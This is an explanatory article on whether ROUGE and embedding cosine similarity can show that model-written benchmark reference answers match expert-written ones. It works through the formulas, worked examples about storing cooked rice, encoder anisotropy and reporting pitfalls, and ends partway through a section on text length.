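# Checking synthetic reference answers against expert-written ones with embedding similarity and ROUGE: what the scores can and cannot show

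## What are synthetic reference answers, and why compare them with expert ones?

A reference answer is the answer graders use to mark other answers to the same question, as when a teacher marks from a key. A benchmark, which is a fixed set of test questions for AI systems, often has one reference answer per question, and a system's score depends on how its answers compare. If the answer is a date or a name, a program can look for an exact match. Questions that call for a sentence or a paragraph are harder to mark because a good answer can take many forms.

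Expert reference answers are written by people qualified in the subject, and synthetic ones by a language model, a program that has learned to write from a large body of text. Synthetic references are much cheaper but may be worse. One way to check is to collect expert answers to a sample of the questions and measure how closely the synthetic answers resemble them. If the two sets score as close in meaning but far apart in wording, the builder of the test may conclude that the synthetic answers have the same content as the expert ones in different words. The usual scores may not be enough to support that conclusion.

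### How graders use a reference

A human grader can read the reference and the answer side by side. Automatic grading works in one of two ways. In the older one, a program scores how similar the answer is to the reference. This assumes that the more an answer resembles the reference, the better it is, as Oliva, Correia and colleagues state in *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric* (2025). Some of these scores compare only words. ROUGE, the best known, is a family of scores that count the words or word sequences two texts share. Others use an encoder, a model that turns a text into a list of numbers called a sentence embedding. The program can then compare two embeddings by their cosine similarity, which is the cosine of the angle between them and equals 1 when they point the same way. In *Focusing on Students, not Machines* (2025), for instance, researchers graded student answers by the cosine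 similarity between each answer and the reference, using the encoder nomic-embed-text-v1.

The newer method is an LLM judge, a language model that reads the reference and the answer and gives a score. *Automating evaluation of LLM-generated responses to patient questions about rare diseases* tested both methods on responses to patients' questions and correlated the results with physicians' scores, where 1 would mean the same rank order. ROUGE-L, which finds the longest word sequence two texts share, had a correlation of 0.325. BERTScore, which compares embeddings of single words or word pieces, had a correlation of 0.406. GPT-4, when given the reference, had a correlation of 0.758.

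Under either method, a bad reference answer makes the scores less reliable. An emergency physician audited 241 records for *ClinicalBench* (2026), a test of question answering over hospital notes, and rated 44% of the reference answers fully correct and 29.5% outright wrong. Errors in the reference answers accounted for 63% of the cases in which the automatic grader failed an answer that should have passed.

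### Why builders let models write them

Good expert references take a lot of work. For the 62 questions in *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), specialists with at least five years' experience drafted the answers, and at least two more specialists reviewed each one. Even so, according to the paper, a single expert reference cannot cover every acceptable response. Checking answers is also slow. In *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026), two reviewers solved samples of generated problems and compared results. They needed 58 hours for machine learning and 60 for finance, about 24 minutes a problem.

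Majurski and Matuszek (2025) give two more reasons in *Grounding Synthetic Data Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*. Public benchmarks can leak into the training data of later models, so tests need replacing, and nobody can commission an expert test for every specialty. They also explain why a model's answers might deserve some trust. The model that writes the test turns a source paragraph into a question and an answer, which is easier than answering the question without the paragraph, as the model being tested must do.

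That reasoning applies to references based on a source, but synthetic references differ in how much the model contributes. In *SMILE* (2025), a grading method, the model only expands a short human answer into a sentence, so "8" becomes "The conversion rate of an event is 8" and the fact still comes from a human. For *WixQA* (2025), GPT-4o wrote one question and answer for each of 6,221 help articles, so the model also chose which facts to include. A model that answers without a document has to supply the facts from memory, so its answers need checking most.

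The most direct check is to have people read the synthetic references. Two domain experts read 250 of the WixQA pairs and found over 90% of the answers correct and relevant. Two annotators read 110 pairs in *How Fine-Grained Should a RAG Benchmark Be?* (2026) and found 98.2% of the reference answers acceptable and 90.9% free of invented content. Majurski and Matuszek compared model rankings on the synthetic and human tests, rather than the texts themselves, and found a rank correlation of 0.96.

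The similarity check is an alternative to these. Experts answer a sample of the questions, ideally without seeing the model's answers. A program then computes the cosine similarity and ROUGE score for each pair of answers and averages each score across all pairs. If the expert answers already exist, the check takes very little work, which is most of its appeal.

### The check in published work

It is hard to find a published study that compares synthetic references with expert answers and then defends the synthetic ones by citing a favourable cosine or ROUGE score. Several studies come close, but each differs in some part.

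The closest study in procedure is *Helping the Helper* (2026), on technology support for older adults. It compared model-written paraphrases and solutions with expert-written ones by cosine similarity, ROUGE-L, BERTScore and BLEU, another word-overlap score. But it used the expert text as the standard for testing the model's text. The closest in purpose is *SCALEFeedback* (2025), which built synthetic student assignments for research on feedback and defended them by their resemblance to real ones. It sampled 500 pairs and reported cosine similarities above 0.9. These were calculated from profiles of 83 stylistic and psychological word features and 68 indices of readability and syntax, not from an encoder's embeddings. They are therefore evidence that the synthetic work reads like student work, but little evidence that it has the same content.

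Two other studies made the same kind of comparison for questions instead of answers. *Evaluating large language models for evidence-based clinical question answering* measured the cosine similarity between questions three reviewers wrote on 25 medical abstracts and a model's questions on the same abstracts. It also tested whether models answered the two sets equally well, which bears more directly on whether one set can replace the other. *Formalized Information Needs Improve Large-Language-Model Relevance Judgments* (2026) compared a model's descriptions of what a searcher wants with the originals from TREC, a long-running evaluation of search engines. In one comparison, ROUGE ranged from 0.1 to 0.24, depending on the model's input. The synthetic descriptions were also longer than the originals.

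In *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants* (2026), a human reviewer and four chatbots answered the same questions about a published simulation study. Over 44 questions, the cosine similarity between human and chatbot answers averaged 0.497, with a standard deviation of 0.174, and the researchers concluded that alignment was weak. Their scale treats any cosine of 0.8 or more as "close semantic equivalence", so an average of 0.85 would have counted as proof of shared meaning even if nobody had read the answers.

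Other papers make the same inference more openly. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) uses the cosine between embeddings from OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002 to measure how much meaning survives when a model rewrites a text. It supports this with a small human check, in which four of the authors rated 20 pairs and gave an average of 2.97 out of 3. *Assessing LLM Reliability on Temporally Recent Open-Domain Questions* (2026) reports as its central finding that every model's answers shared few words with the references, yet every model scored a cosine above 0.99 with the encoder RoBERTa-large. The paper interprets these cosines as high semantic alignment.

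That last study used these scores to grade systems, which is by far their more common use. *CRISS* (Seth, Beheshti and colleagues, 2026) used ROUGE, BERTScore and cosine similarity to evaluate a chatbot for cancer registrars. In *Evaluating the Performance of LLMs in Drafting NIH Data Management Plans* (2026), GPT averaged a cosine similarity of 0.64 and a ROUGE score of 0.28 against 26 reference plans, slightly ahead of Llama on both. Studies like these take the reference as given and count a low score against the system, whereas a check on synthetic references tests the references themselves.

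The two are easy to confuse when a grading study uses synthetic references. In *Can Small Language Models Handle Context-Summarized Multi-Turn Customer-Service QA?*, Cooray, Sumanathilaka and Raju (2026) had GPT-4.1 polish the reference answers, then scored twelve models on 36,669 test items using ROUGE-L and the cosine similarity of all-mpnet-base-v2 embeddings. LLaMA-3.1-8B, a small model they had trained on the same kind of answers, beat GPT-4.1 on cosine similarity (0.71 to 0.67) and ROUGE-L (0.39 to 0.30), but an LLM judge preferred GPT-4.1 (4.15 to 3.79 out of 5). The similarity scores measure how closely each model's answers resemble the references, without testing the references themselves. *Fine-Tuning a 7B Advisor on Free-Tier GPUs* (2025) notes that with Gemini-written references, such scores measure "fidelity to the synthetic distribution rather than ground-truth quality".

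### The argument, step by step

Written out in full, the case for the synthetic references goes like this:

1. The cosine similarity between the synthetic and the expert references is high, so they mean the same.
2. The ROUGE score is low, so they differ only in wording.
3. Therefore the synthetic references can replace the expert ones.

In the second step, a low ROUGE score shows that the wording differs, but the claim that only the wording differs depends entirely on step 1. Two answers on unrelated subjects also share few words, so we would expect low scores from useless references as well as from good paraphrases.

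Step 3 goes beyond the evidence by generalizing from the sample to all the references and by inferring usefulness from sameness of meaning. Even within the sample, the average can hide low-scoring pairs. If 95 pairs score 0.92 and five score 0.60, the mean is still just over 0.90.

Still, if step 1 held for every reference and the experts were right, the synthetic references would be right too, because a text that makes exactly the same claims as a true text is also true. The argument depends almost entirely on whether a high cosine shows that two texts mean the same thing, and that needs a definition.

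One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Two answers are semantically equivalent if each entails the other, so that both commit their authors to the same claims. Four answers to the question "How long does cooked rice keep?" show what this demands:

- Expert: "Store cooked rice in the fridge and eat it within one day."
- Paraphrase: "Leftover rice should be refrigerated and finished by the next day."
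- Altered copy: "Store cooked rice in the fridge and eat it within one week."
- Off-question answer: "Rinse rice before cooking and use two cups of water per cup."

Strictly, an instruction is neither true nor false, so we treat the expert's answer as a claim that cooked rice keeps for one day in the fridge and no longer, and assume it is true. The paraphrase is then equivalent for practical purposes, although "by the next day" may mean more than 24 hours. The altered copy contradicts the expert's answer, and the off-question answer neither entails it nor conflicts with it. *Semantic-KG* (2025), a method for building tests of similarity scores, uses the same contrast as the paraphrase and the altered copy, between texts that differ in form but agree in meaning and texts that look alike but disagree.

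Entailment can also hold in only one direction. The expert's answer entails "Keep cooked rice in the fridge", but not the reverse. As a reference, that sentence would be true and on topic but incomplete. Such partial matches are common enough that *How Correct Is Your Answer?* (2026) sorts the relation between a system's answer and the reference into eight classes instead of two.

### Four claims in one conclusion

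The claim that synthetic references can replace expert ones might mean that both make the same claims (semantic equivalence), that what the synthetic references state is true (factual accuracy), that they read as if an expert had written them (likeness of style), or that graders who use them mark answers correctly (fitness for grading). People confuse these meanings, partly because a good reference has all four properties, although a reference can have any one of them without the others.

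Suppose an expert means to write that leftover rice keeps for one day in the fridge but writes "week" by mistake, and the model faithfully rewords this as "Pop your leftover rice in the fridge and you've got seven days!" The two references are equivalent, but the synthetic one is false, sounds nothing like the expert, and would cause a correct answer of one day to be marked wrong.

The off-question answer is passable cooking advice, so it can be accurate without being equivalent to anything the expert said. It is useless for marking answers about storage. It shares the expert's clipped, instructional style, but a chatty version would be just as accurate.

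The altered copy matches the expert's sentence structure, tone and all but one of the expert's words, but grading against it would reward the wrong answer. Models can also match the content of a text without matching its style. In *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025), researchers gave models a summary of the content and asked them to write like particular everyday authors. The results scored at least 0.74 for semantic similarity to the human texts, but the models still struggled to imitate the style.

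Fitness for grading is the least obvious of the four, because a flawed reference can still be good enough to grade with. Suppose the reference is "The fridge kills every germ, so your leftover rice is fine till tomorrow and then it's bin time!" The reason is false, since cold slows most germs without killing them. The expert never said it, and no food scientist would put it that way. A grader who marks only the time limit would still give every answer the right mark. Similarly, in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), LLM judges graded more accurately with references from small, weak models than with no reference at all. How flawed a reference can be before the marks suffer also depends on the grader. A similarity score is computed from the whole rice answer, including the false claim about germs, whereas a person with a marking scheme can check only the number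 of days.

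## What does ROUGE count?

Chin-Yew Lin released ROUGE in 2004 to score computer-written summaries in place of a human judge. The name stands for Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation, where "gisting" means summarizing. ROUGE compares a computer's summary with one or more human-written summaries of the same document.

ROUGE is still the usual choice for scoring summaries. *References Matter* (2025), a study of how the choice of reference affects such scores, found that 79% of the recent summarization papers it surveyed used ROUGE. Word counting suits summaries better than free answers, because people who summarize the same article all draw on its names and phrases. People who answer a question from their own knowledge have no common text to borrow from.

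### The formulas

ROUGE-N counts n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words. The program first finds how many n-grams the two texts share. A word that occurs twice in one text and once in the other counts as one match. It then calculates up to three numbers:

- Recall = shared n-grams ÷ n-grams in the reference
- Precision = shared n-grams ÷ n-grams in the answer
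- F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, an average that is closer to the lower of the two. It equals twice the number of shared n-grams, divided by the total number of n-grams in both texts.

ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence, the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order. Other words may stand in between. Recall is the length of that series divided by the number of words in the reference, and precision is its length divided by the number of words in the answer. Lin combined the two with a weight β:

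F = (1 + β²) × precision × recall ÷ (recall + β² × precision)

The ROUGE-L F-measure equals F1 when β is 1 and moves towards recall as β grows. Every word in the longest common subsequence also counts as a match in ROUGE-1, so the ROUGE-L F1 for a pair of texts can never be higher than their ROUGE-1 F1.

### Scoring the rice answers

The expert's answer, "Store cooked rice in the fridge and eat it within one day", has 12 words and 11 pairs of neighbouring words. These are the F1 scores of the other three answers against it, ignoring capitals and punctuation:

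| Answer | Words | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase ("Leftover rice should be refrigerated and finished by the next day") | 11 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.26 |
| Altered copy (as the expert's, but "one week") | 12 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Off-question answer ("Rinse rice before cooking and use two cups of water per cup") | 12 | 0.17 | 0 | 0.17 |

The paraphrase shares four words with the expert's answer: "rice", "and", "the" and "day". The two texts have 23 words in total, so ROUGE-1 is 8/23, or 0.35. No pair of adjacent words appears in both texts, so ROUGE-2 is zero. The expert writes "the" before "and", but the paraphrase reverses them, so the longest common subsequence can include only one of the two. That subsequence has three words, so ROUGE-L is 6/23, or 0.26.

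The altered copy keeps 11 of the 12 words and 10 of the 11 pairs, so it scores far above the correct paraphrase even though it contradicts the expert.

The off-question answer shares only "rice" and "and", for a ROUGE-1 of 4/24. The paraphrase has two more matching words, one of which is "the". ROUGE-2 gives both answers the same score.

Stemming, a common setting meant to help match related words, narrows the gap further here. It reduces words to their stems before counting, so "cooked" and "cooking" both become "cook". The off-question answer then has three matches instead of two, and its ROUGE-1 rises to 6/24, or 0.25. The paraphrase stays at 0.35 because "refrigerated" and "fridge" have different stems.

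### How length changes the score

Suppose the expert had written only "One day in the fridge", and the model had written "Cooked rice keeps for one day in the fridge, so cool it quickly, cover it well and label the box". All five of the expert's words appear in the model's answer, so recall is 1. Only five of the model's 20 words match, so precision is 0.25 and F1 is 0.40. If the model had written just "One day", precision would be 1, recall 0.40 and F1 0.57.

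Recall alone therefore favours long answers. *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* (2025) warns that recall might not penalize a summary for being too long. This mattered less in the summarization contests of ROUGE's early years, which set length limits. *References Matter* reports that the human summaries in the data from one contest, DUC 2004, are at most 75 characters long.

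ROUGE-1 F1 penalizes length, and the penalty can hide a complete match. A 20-word answer cannot score above 0.40 against a five-word reference, since at most five words can match. The same limit holds whenever one text is four times as long as the other, so synthetic references four times as long as the expert ones cannot pass 0.40 even if they contain every word the experts wrote. A low score can therefore reflect extra text rather than different wording. Reporting recall and precision separately, or at least the average lengths, would reveal this.

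*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tested two small language models on factual questions and counted an answer as correct if its ROUGE-L F1 reached 0.3, a threshold taken from earlier work. Answers of more than 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) consistently scored below 0.3, whether or not they were right. This is because a 100-word answer cannot reach 0.3 unless the reference has at least 18 words, and one of the references was just "1813".

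Changing the format of the answers changed their ROUGE scores substantially. On a set of real Google queries, ROUGE-L passed 7.8% of the answers from Mistral, one of the models tested, while an LLM judge passed 39.0%. The researchers then added five sample questions with very short answers to the prompt. The ROUGE-L pass rate rose to 20.9%, but the judge's fell slightly, to 35.8%. Accuracy had not improved according to the judge, so most of the ROUGE gain probably came from answers that matched the form of the references more closely.

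### The settings a report must state

"ROUGE = 0.30" is ambiguous unless the reader knows the variant and whether the number is recall, precision or F1. For example, *Rethinking Communication Metrics* (2026) compares "It is freezing today" with the reference "The weather is cold today" and gives 0.4 for ROUGE-1 and 0.44 for ROUGE-L. The ROUGE-L score is higher only because it is an F1 score, while the ROUGE-1 score is recall. As F1 scores, both are 0.44.

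The choice of ROUGE variant also matters when answers have several sentences. ROUGE-L treats the whole text as one string of words, while ROUGE-Lsum compares it sentence by sentence. If two answers consist of the same two sentences in opposite order, ROUGE-Lsum gives them a perfect score, but ROUGE-L may give them only about half that.

In a comparison of synthetic and expert-written answers, either set can serve as "the reference" in the ROUGE formulas. Swapping the sets swaps precision and recall but leaves F1 unchanged. Anyone who reports recall should therefore state which set's n-gram count was the denominator.

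The tokenizer, which splits text into units for counting, can matter even more. *Comparing Approaches to Automatic Summarization in Less-Resourced Languages* (2025) warns that the ROUGE package in Hugging Face's popular evaluate library can return zero or near-zero scores for languages in non-Latin scripts unless the user supplies a tokenizer. The default tokenizer keeps only the letters a to z and digits, which leaves nothing to count in a Georgian or Khmer sentence. A builder who did not know this might take the zero as proof that the wording is original. *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* notes that a score of exactly 0 or 1 across a large dataset often points to an implementation error.

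A report should also state whether the program used stemming and, if there were several expert answers per question, whether it kept the best score or averaged them. If a second expert had written "Refrigerate leftover rice and finish it by the next day", the paraphrase would share seven words with that answer and have a ROUGE-1 of 14/21, or 0.67. It scored 0.35 against the first expert's answer, so the best score would be 0.67 and the average 0.51. The software library described in TorchMetrics' *ROUGE Score* keeps the best score and doesn't use stemming by default, so users can overlook both choices.

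This example also shows how much a ROUGE score depends on which expert wrote the reference. *References Matter* measured this effect by repeatedly drawing different sets of human summaries, ranking the same systems against each set and checking how well the rankings agreed. In a collection of 100 news articles with 11 human summaries each, ROUGE using the score from the best-matching reference needed five to ten references to give rankings as stable as those from BERTScore, the embedding-based score, with one. Averaging ROUGE scores over the references made the rankings more stable. A check on synthetic references usually has only one expert answer per question, the case in which ROUGE is least dependable.

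### Incomparable and faulty software

Even with the same stated settings, two reports may give different ROUGE scores because they used different programs to compute them. *Instructive Dialogue Summarization with Query Aggregations* (2023) found three programs in wide use in its field, with varied results: Lin's original, a Python version that reproduces its scores, and a separate Python version that Hugging Face adopted. The paper used the Hugging Face version for its main results and repeated them with the other Python version so that readers could compare them with earlier papers.

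Max Grusky's *Rogue Scores* (2023) examined the problem on a much larger scale, reviewing more than two thousand publications that used ROUGE. Papers routinely omitted the settings, which made most of the reported scores impossible to reproduce. Procedures also varied between papers, and the differences were often large enough to change the scores and undermine comparisons. Thousands of papers used nonstandard packages with defects that produced incorrect scores. Grusky could not determine how many published conclusions this affected, because papers rarely name their software, which makes it hard for readers to tell correct scores from incorrect ones.

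A later survey, *Automatic Metrics in Natural Language Generation* (Schmidtová, Mahamood and colleagues, 2024), found the same gap in reporting. It covered 110 papers from two conferences, and 62.6% of those using ROUGE gave no implementation details. The papers date from 2023, the year Grusky's review appeared, so the figure cannot show whether the review changed reporting practice. Some researchers did act on the review. *An Empirical Analysis of Diversity in Argument Summarization* (2024) cites Grusky when it sets out its full ROUGE configuration, and it uses a package that runs Lin's original program.

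A ROUGE score from another paper is therefore a poor basis for judging synthetic references. Any score used for comparison, such as the score between answers to different questions, should come from the same program with the same settings.

### What a score establishes

If the settings and text lengths are known, a ROUGE score shows how much wording two texts share, but not which words. An 11-word answer that shared only "in", "the", "it" and "and" with the expert's would have the same ROUGE-1 as the paraphrase. Shared wording is most informative when any good answer must include certain words, and *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* recommends ROUGE for questions whose reference contains several such key terms.

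High scores can establish the stronger conclusion that one text is close to a copy of the other. ROUGE-1 alone is not enough for this because it ignores word order. "Cool then cover" and "cover then cool" give opposite instructions but have a perfect ROUGE-1. Their ROUGE-2 is 0 and their ROUGE-L is 0.33. When ROUGE-2 is also high, as with the altered copy, the texts must share many pairs of adjacent words, which rarely happens by accident unless the answers are very short.

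This kind of overlap depends partly on the model's prompt. Jaaouine and King (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Zero-Shot Scientific Summarisation*, had six models summarize the abstracts of eight papers on yeast biotechnology. Some prompts repeated one or two sentences from the abstract. The resulting summaries shared significantly more wording with the abstract, even when the repeated sentences were chosen at random. The researchers use this overlap as an indirect measure of how faithful the summaries are, but the models could have produced the same result simply by copying more.

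Near-copying between synthetic and expert-written answers would be concerning because it suggests that they were not produced independently. The model may have had access to the expert's answer, the expert may have edited the model's, or both may have copied from the same guideline. Very short answers, such as "one day in the fridge", are an exception because there are few ways to word them.

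## What does cosine similarity between embeddings measure?

Cosine similarity compares the numbers an encoder produces for one whole text with those it produces for another, so what it measures depends on how the encoder produces them. An encoder tends to give similar numbers to words that people use in similar ways, so the score can reflect the similarity between "refrigerated" in a synthetic answer and "fridge" in the expert's. ROUGE doesn't count those two words as a match.

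### From a text to a vector

The encoder splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector for each. It then passes these vectors through a stack of layers, often 12 or 24. Each layer updates every token's vector using information from the other tokens, so "keeps" ends up with different numbers in "rice keeps for a day" and "she keeps bees". The resulting contextual vectors each have several hundred numbers, or dimensions (768 in many encoders).

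An answer of 15 tokens now has 15 vectors, which must be reduced to one for the comparison. This step is called pooling. Some encoders use mean pooling, which averages the token vectors dimension by dimension. Others keep only the vector of a special token at the start of the text, or that of the last token.

In models without further training, this choice can change the cosine completely. Nastase and Merlo (2025), in *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces*, compared several vectors made from the same sentence. In two of their four models, the averaged vector and the start token's vector had a cosine near 0, yet they did about equally well on a benchmark of 216 language tasks. In a third model, RoBERTa, the two vectors had a high cosine but performed very differently. A high cosine therefore did not reliably show that two vectors held the same information.

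### The formula

For two vectors u and v with d dimensions:

cos(u, v) = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + u_d v_d) ÷ (|u| × |v|)

Here |u| is the length of u, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Dividing by the lengths makes the result depend only on the angle between the vectors, and it always lies between −1 and 1.

Suppose an encoder gave two texts the three-dimensional vectors (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1). Multiplying the vectors dimension by dimension and adding the products gives 100. Each vector has a length of √101, so the cosine is 100/101, or 0.99. The whole score comes from the first dimension. If every text has a 10 there, that dimension carries no information about either text. Subtracting the shared mean of (10, 0, 0) leaves (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), which have a cosine of 0.

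A third text, (10, 1, 0.2), nearly matches the first. The cosine between the first and third texts is 0.9998 before the subtraction and 0.98 after it. The raw scores correctly rank this pair as more similar than the first and second texts, but anyone who saw only the 0.99 for the first two would think they were nearly identical.

### How training decides what counts as close

Models such as BERT and RoBERTa learn by filling in hidden words, a task that does not require sentences with the same meaning to have vectors that point in the same direction. *Focusing on Students, not Machines* points out that an encoder must be trained for cosine comparison before the cosine similarity between its embeddings can measure similarity in meaning.

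*Sentence-BERT*, a 2019 paper by Nils Reimers and Iryna Gurevych, provided such training. The method passes two sentences through the same network, compares their vectors and adjusts the network according to a label for the pair. Another version uses three sentences and adjusts the network until the first is closer to the second than to the third. The method is also faster than BERT, which has to process every pair of sentences together. Finding the most similar pair among 10,000 sentences took about 65 hours with BERT and about five seconds with one stored vector per sentence.

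Many later encoders use contrastive training, in which the network has to pick out a text's partner from a batch of other texts. For a text a with partner p, training tries to reduce this loss:

loss = −log [ e^(cos(a, p)/τ) ÷ Σ e^(cos(a, x)/τ) ]

The sum runs over every candidate x, including p. The loss depends only on how far the partner's cosine exceeds those of the other candidates, so nothing in the formula forces the cosines of unrelated texts down to 0. The temperature τ sets how large a lead the partner needs. With τ at 0.05, a lead of 0.1 makes the partner's term about seven times as large as another candidate's. With τ at 0.01, the same lead makes it about 22,000 times as large, so small leads are enough and the cosines can stay close together.

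An encoder's training pairs determine which texts it places close together. Some encoders are trained on paraphrases. Encoders for search are also trained to place a question near a passage that answers it, even though the two differ in meaning.

Researchers usually test the result against human ratings of semantic textual similarity. People rate pairs of sentences from 0 to 5. A 5 means the sentences are completely equivalent, and a 4 means they differ only in unimportant details. A 3 means they are roughly equivalent, but important information differs or is missing. A 2 means they share some details, a 1 means they share only a topic, and a 0 means they have nothing in common. Only a 5 meets the definition of semantic equivalence used here, so an encoder can match these ratings perfectly and still give fairly high cosines to pairs that make different claims.

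The standard test result is a rank correlation between cosines and ratings, which measures how well an encoder orders the pairs, whatever the cosine values are. It is also weak evidence about long answers, because only 15 of the 2,758 texts in the test set of the best-known collection, the STS Benchmark, have more than one sentence (Tacheny, 2026, *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*).

### BERTScore compares token by token

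*BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) uses the same contextual vectors but does not pool them. It matches each token in the reference with the most similar token in the answer, by cosine, and averages these best matches to get recall. Averaging the best matches for the answer's tokens gives precision, and F1 combines the two as in ROUGE. If a reference's two tokens have best matches of 0.9 and 0.8, recall is 0.85. If the answer has two tokens with those same scores and a third whose best match is 0.4, precision is 0.70 and F1 is 0.77. BERTScore can therefore show that one text says more than the other, which a single cosine between pooled vectors cannot.

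BERTScore was designed to recognize paraphrases. Given the reference "people like foreign cars", BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad" higher than the paraphrase "consumers prefer imported cars", because BLEU counts only exact word matches.

Zhang and colleagues also noticed that their scores occupied a narrow range, which made them hard to read. For each language and model, they made a million pairs of random sentences from the web, took the average score b as a baseline, and rescaled:

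rescaled score = (score − b) ÷ (1 − b)

After rescaling, a pair that does no better than random sentences scores 0. The PyPI documentation for *BERTScore* gives one set of example texts a raw F1 of 0.959 and a rescaled F1 of 0.759. Solving the formula for b shows that two random sentences score about 0.83 before rescaling with the default English model, RoBERTa-large. Rescaling is off by default. If a paper reports a BERTScore of 0.85 without stating the setting, the pair could be barely better than random or a rather close match.

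### Why raw values have no fixed meaning

If an encoder spread its vectors evenly in all directions, unrelated texts would have cosines near 0. With 768 dimensions, most would fall within a few hundredths of it. Real encoders often crowd their vectors into a narrow cone instead, a property known as anisotropy. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, measured the average cosine between random pairs of texts for 19 encoders, including these:

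| Encoder | Trained for similarity or search | Average cosine, random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| all-mpnet-base | yes | 0.016 |
| all-MiniLM-L6 | yes | 0.018 |
| BGE-large | yes | 0.308 |
| BERT-base | no | 0.549 |
| E5-large | yes | 0.696 |
| RoBERTa-base | no | 0.954 |
| GPT-2 | no | 0.996 |

With the first encoder, a cosine of 0.70 would be strong evidence that two texts are similar. With E5-large, it would be ordinary for unrelated texts, and with GPT-2 it would be unusually low.

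A model trained for similarity can still have a high baseline cosine. According to the Hugging Face model card *e5 large*, E5-large's cosines fall around 0.7 to 1.0 because it was trained with a temperature of 0.01. The model's developer says in a discussion thread, *Embeddings and Cosine Similarity*, that the usual temperature is 0.05 and that the lower one improved ranking in preliminary tests.

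Users have repeatedly reported high cosine similarity between unrelated texts. In *cosine similarity very high for any pair of sentences*, GiliGold reported a cosine of 0.75 between a sentence about record company profits and one about painting on canvas, and 0.85 between the single words "beautiful" and "wound". The developer replied that only the relative order of the scores matters. In *Cosine Similarity is always HIGH*, a user of gte-large got 0.79 between a sentence about a person giving their name and a string of random letters, and only 0.84 between the same sentence and "My name is Edward".

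Tacheny compared cosine similarity with human similarity ratings for 1,379 sentence pairs from the STS Benchmark, using six common encoders. Pairs with a cosine near 0.8 had average human ratings of 3.5 to 3.8 out of 5 with three of the encoders, 3.2 with bge-base, and about 1 with e5-base and gte-base. With e5-base, two sentences that just reach the extraction-assistant study's 0.8 threshold for close equivalence typically have little in common beyond their topic.

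Yet of the six encoders, e5-base had the highest rank correlation with the human ratings, 0.864. It was the best at ordering pairs even though its cosines were among the worst as absolute values. The argument for synthetic references starts from a single high average, so it relies on the absolute value.

Tacheny proposes calibrating the scores, and fitted an increasing curve for each encoder that converts cosines into human ratings. Before calibration, 29% to 73% of the pairs that passed a threshold of 0.8 had a human rating of at least 4, depending on the encoder. After calibration, 79% to 86% did. The curves did not transfer to two other collections, in which people had rated how related the sentences were. A builder who wanted calibrated scores would therefore need people to rate pairs of answers from the test itself. If those people are qualified, they could judge equivalence directly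 instead.

The baseline also depends on the texts. *Where A Small Language Model Helps in Invoice Categorisation* (2026) found average cosines of 0.28 to 0.50 between any two inputs with a Sentence-BERT encoder, depending on which invoice details the inputs included. Reference answers from one specialty may resemble each other in the same way, so a baseline from random web sentences could be too low for them. Some researchers check the baseline before they choose an encoder. *An Automated Length-Aware Quality Metric for Summarization* (2025) needed unrelated texts to score 0 and notes that many encoders fail this requirement.

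### When cosine also gets the order wrong

In the three-dimensional example, the first number was the same for every text, so it raised all the scores without changing their order. A dimension that is large and also varies from text to text can change the order too. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) looked for such dimensions in BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet. They calculated how much each of the 768 dimensions contributed to the cosine, averaged over 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. In two layers of XLNet, a single dimension contributed at least 99% of the average cosine.

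They then deleted the dimensions that contributed most and recomputed the scores. After they deleted one dimension from XLNet's final layer, the new cosines explained only 2.8% of the variation in the old ones. After they deleted three from RoBERTa's final layer, the new cosines explained 30%. The original scores had mostly reflected a few "rogue" dimensions, which correlated strongly with a token's position and with punctuation. Subtracting each dimension's mean and dividing by its standard deviation brought the cosines closer to human judgments of word similarity.

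These results concern tokens, but the embeddings of whole sentences can also have high cosines with one another. Jiang, Jiao and colleagues (2022), in *PromptBERT*, embedded 100,000 random Wikipedia sentences by averaging each sentence's final-layer token vectors. The mean cosine between sentences was 0.49 for one version of BERT-base, 0.75 for another and 0.96 for RoBERTa-base. The researchers also found that a high mean does not by itself make an encoder bad at ordering pairs, since the BERT version with a mean of 0.75 matched human ratings better than the one with 0.49.

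Parupudi attributes poor ordering to variance concentrated in a few dimensions, and a high average cosine is only a rough sign of that. On the nine encoders with the most concentrated variance, simple alternatives such as comparing the rank order of the embeddings' values beat cosine by about 0.05 in rank correlation. On the other ten, including E5-large, no alternative helped by a usable margin. Removing the ten most dominant directions from the first nine encoders' embeddings raised cosine's average correlation with the labels from 0.32 to 0.42, while removing ten random directions hardly changed the alternatives' advantage. By contrast, *Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026) reports that its own order-based measure consistently does better than cosine across diverse encoders. The two papers test different measures, so both results could hold. Neither gives a reason to distrust a common sentence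 encoder's ordering as much as raw RoBERTa's.

### Length, truncation and prefixes

Longer texts can score higher without being more alike. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) took 20,000 comments of at least 150 words and cut each to its first 10, 20, 40, 80 and 150 words. The authors, topics and comments stayed the same, but the similarity of the collection rose with length, from 0.452 to 0.612 with the sentence encoder BGE. With DeBERTa, which is not trained for similarity, random pairs averaged 0.879 when both comments had fewer than 15 words and 0.970 when both had more than 120. Subtracting the mean vector did not fully remove the effect.

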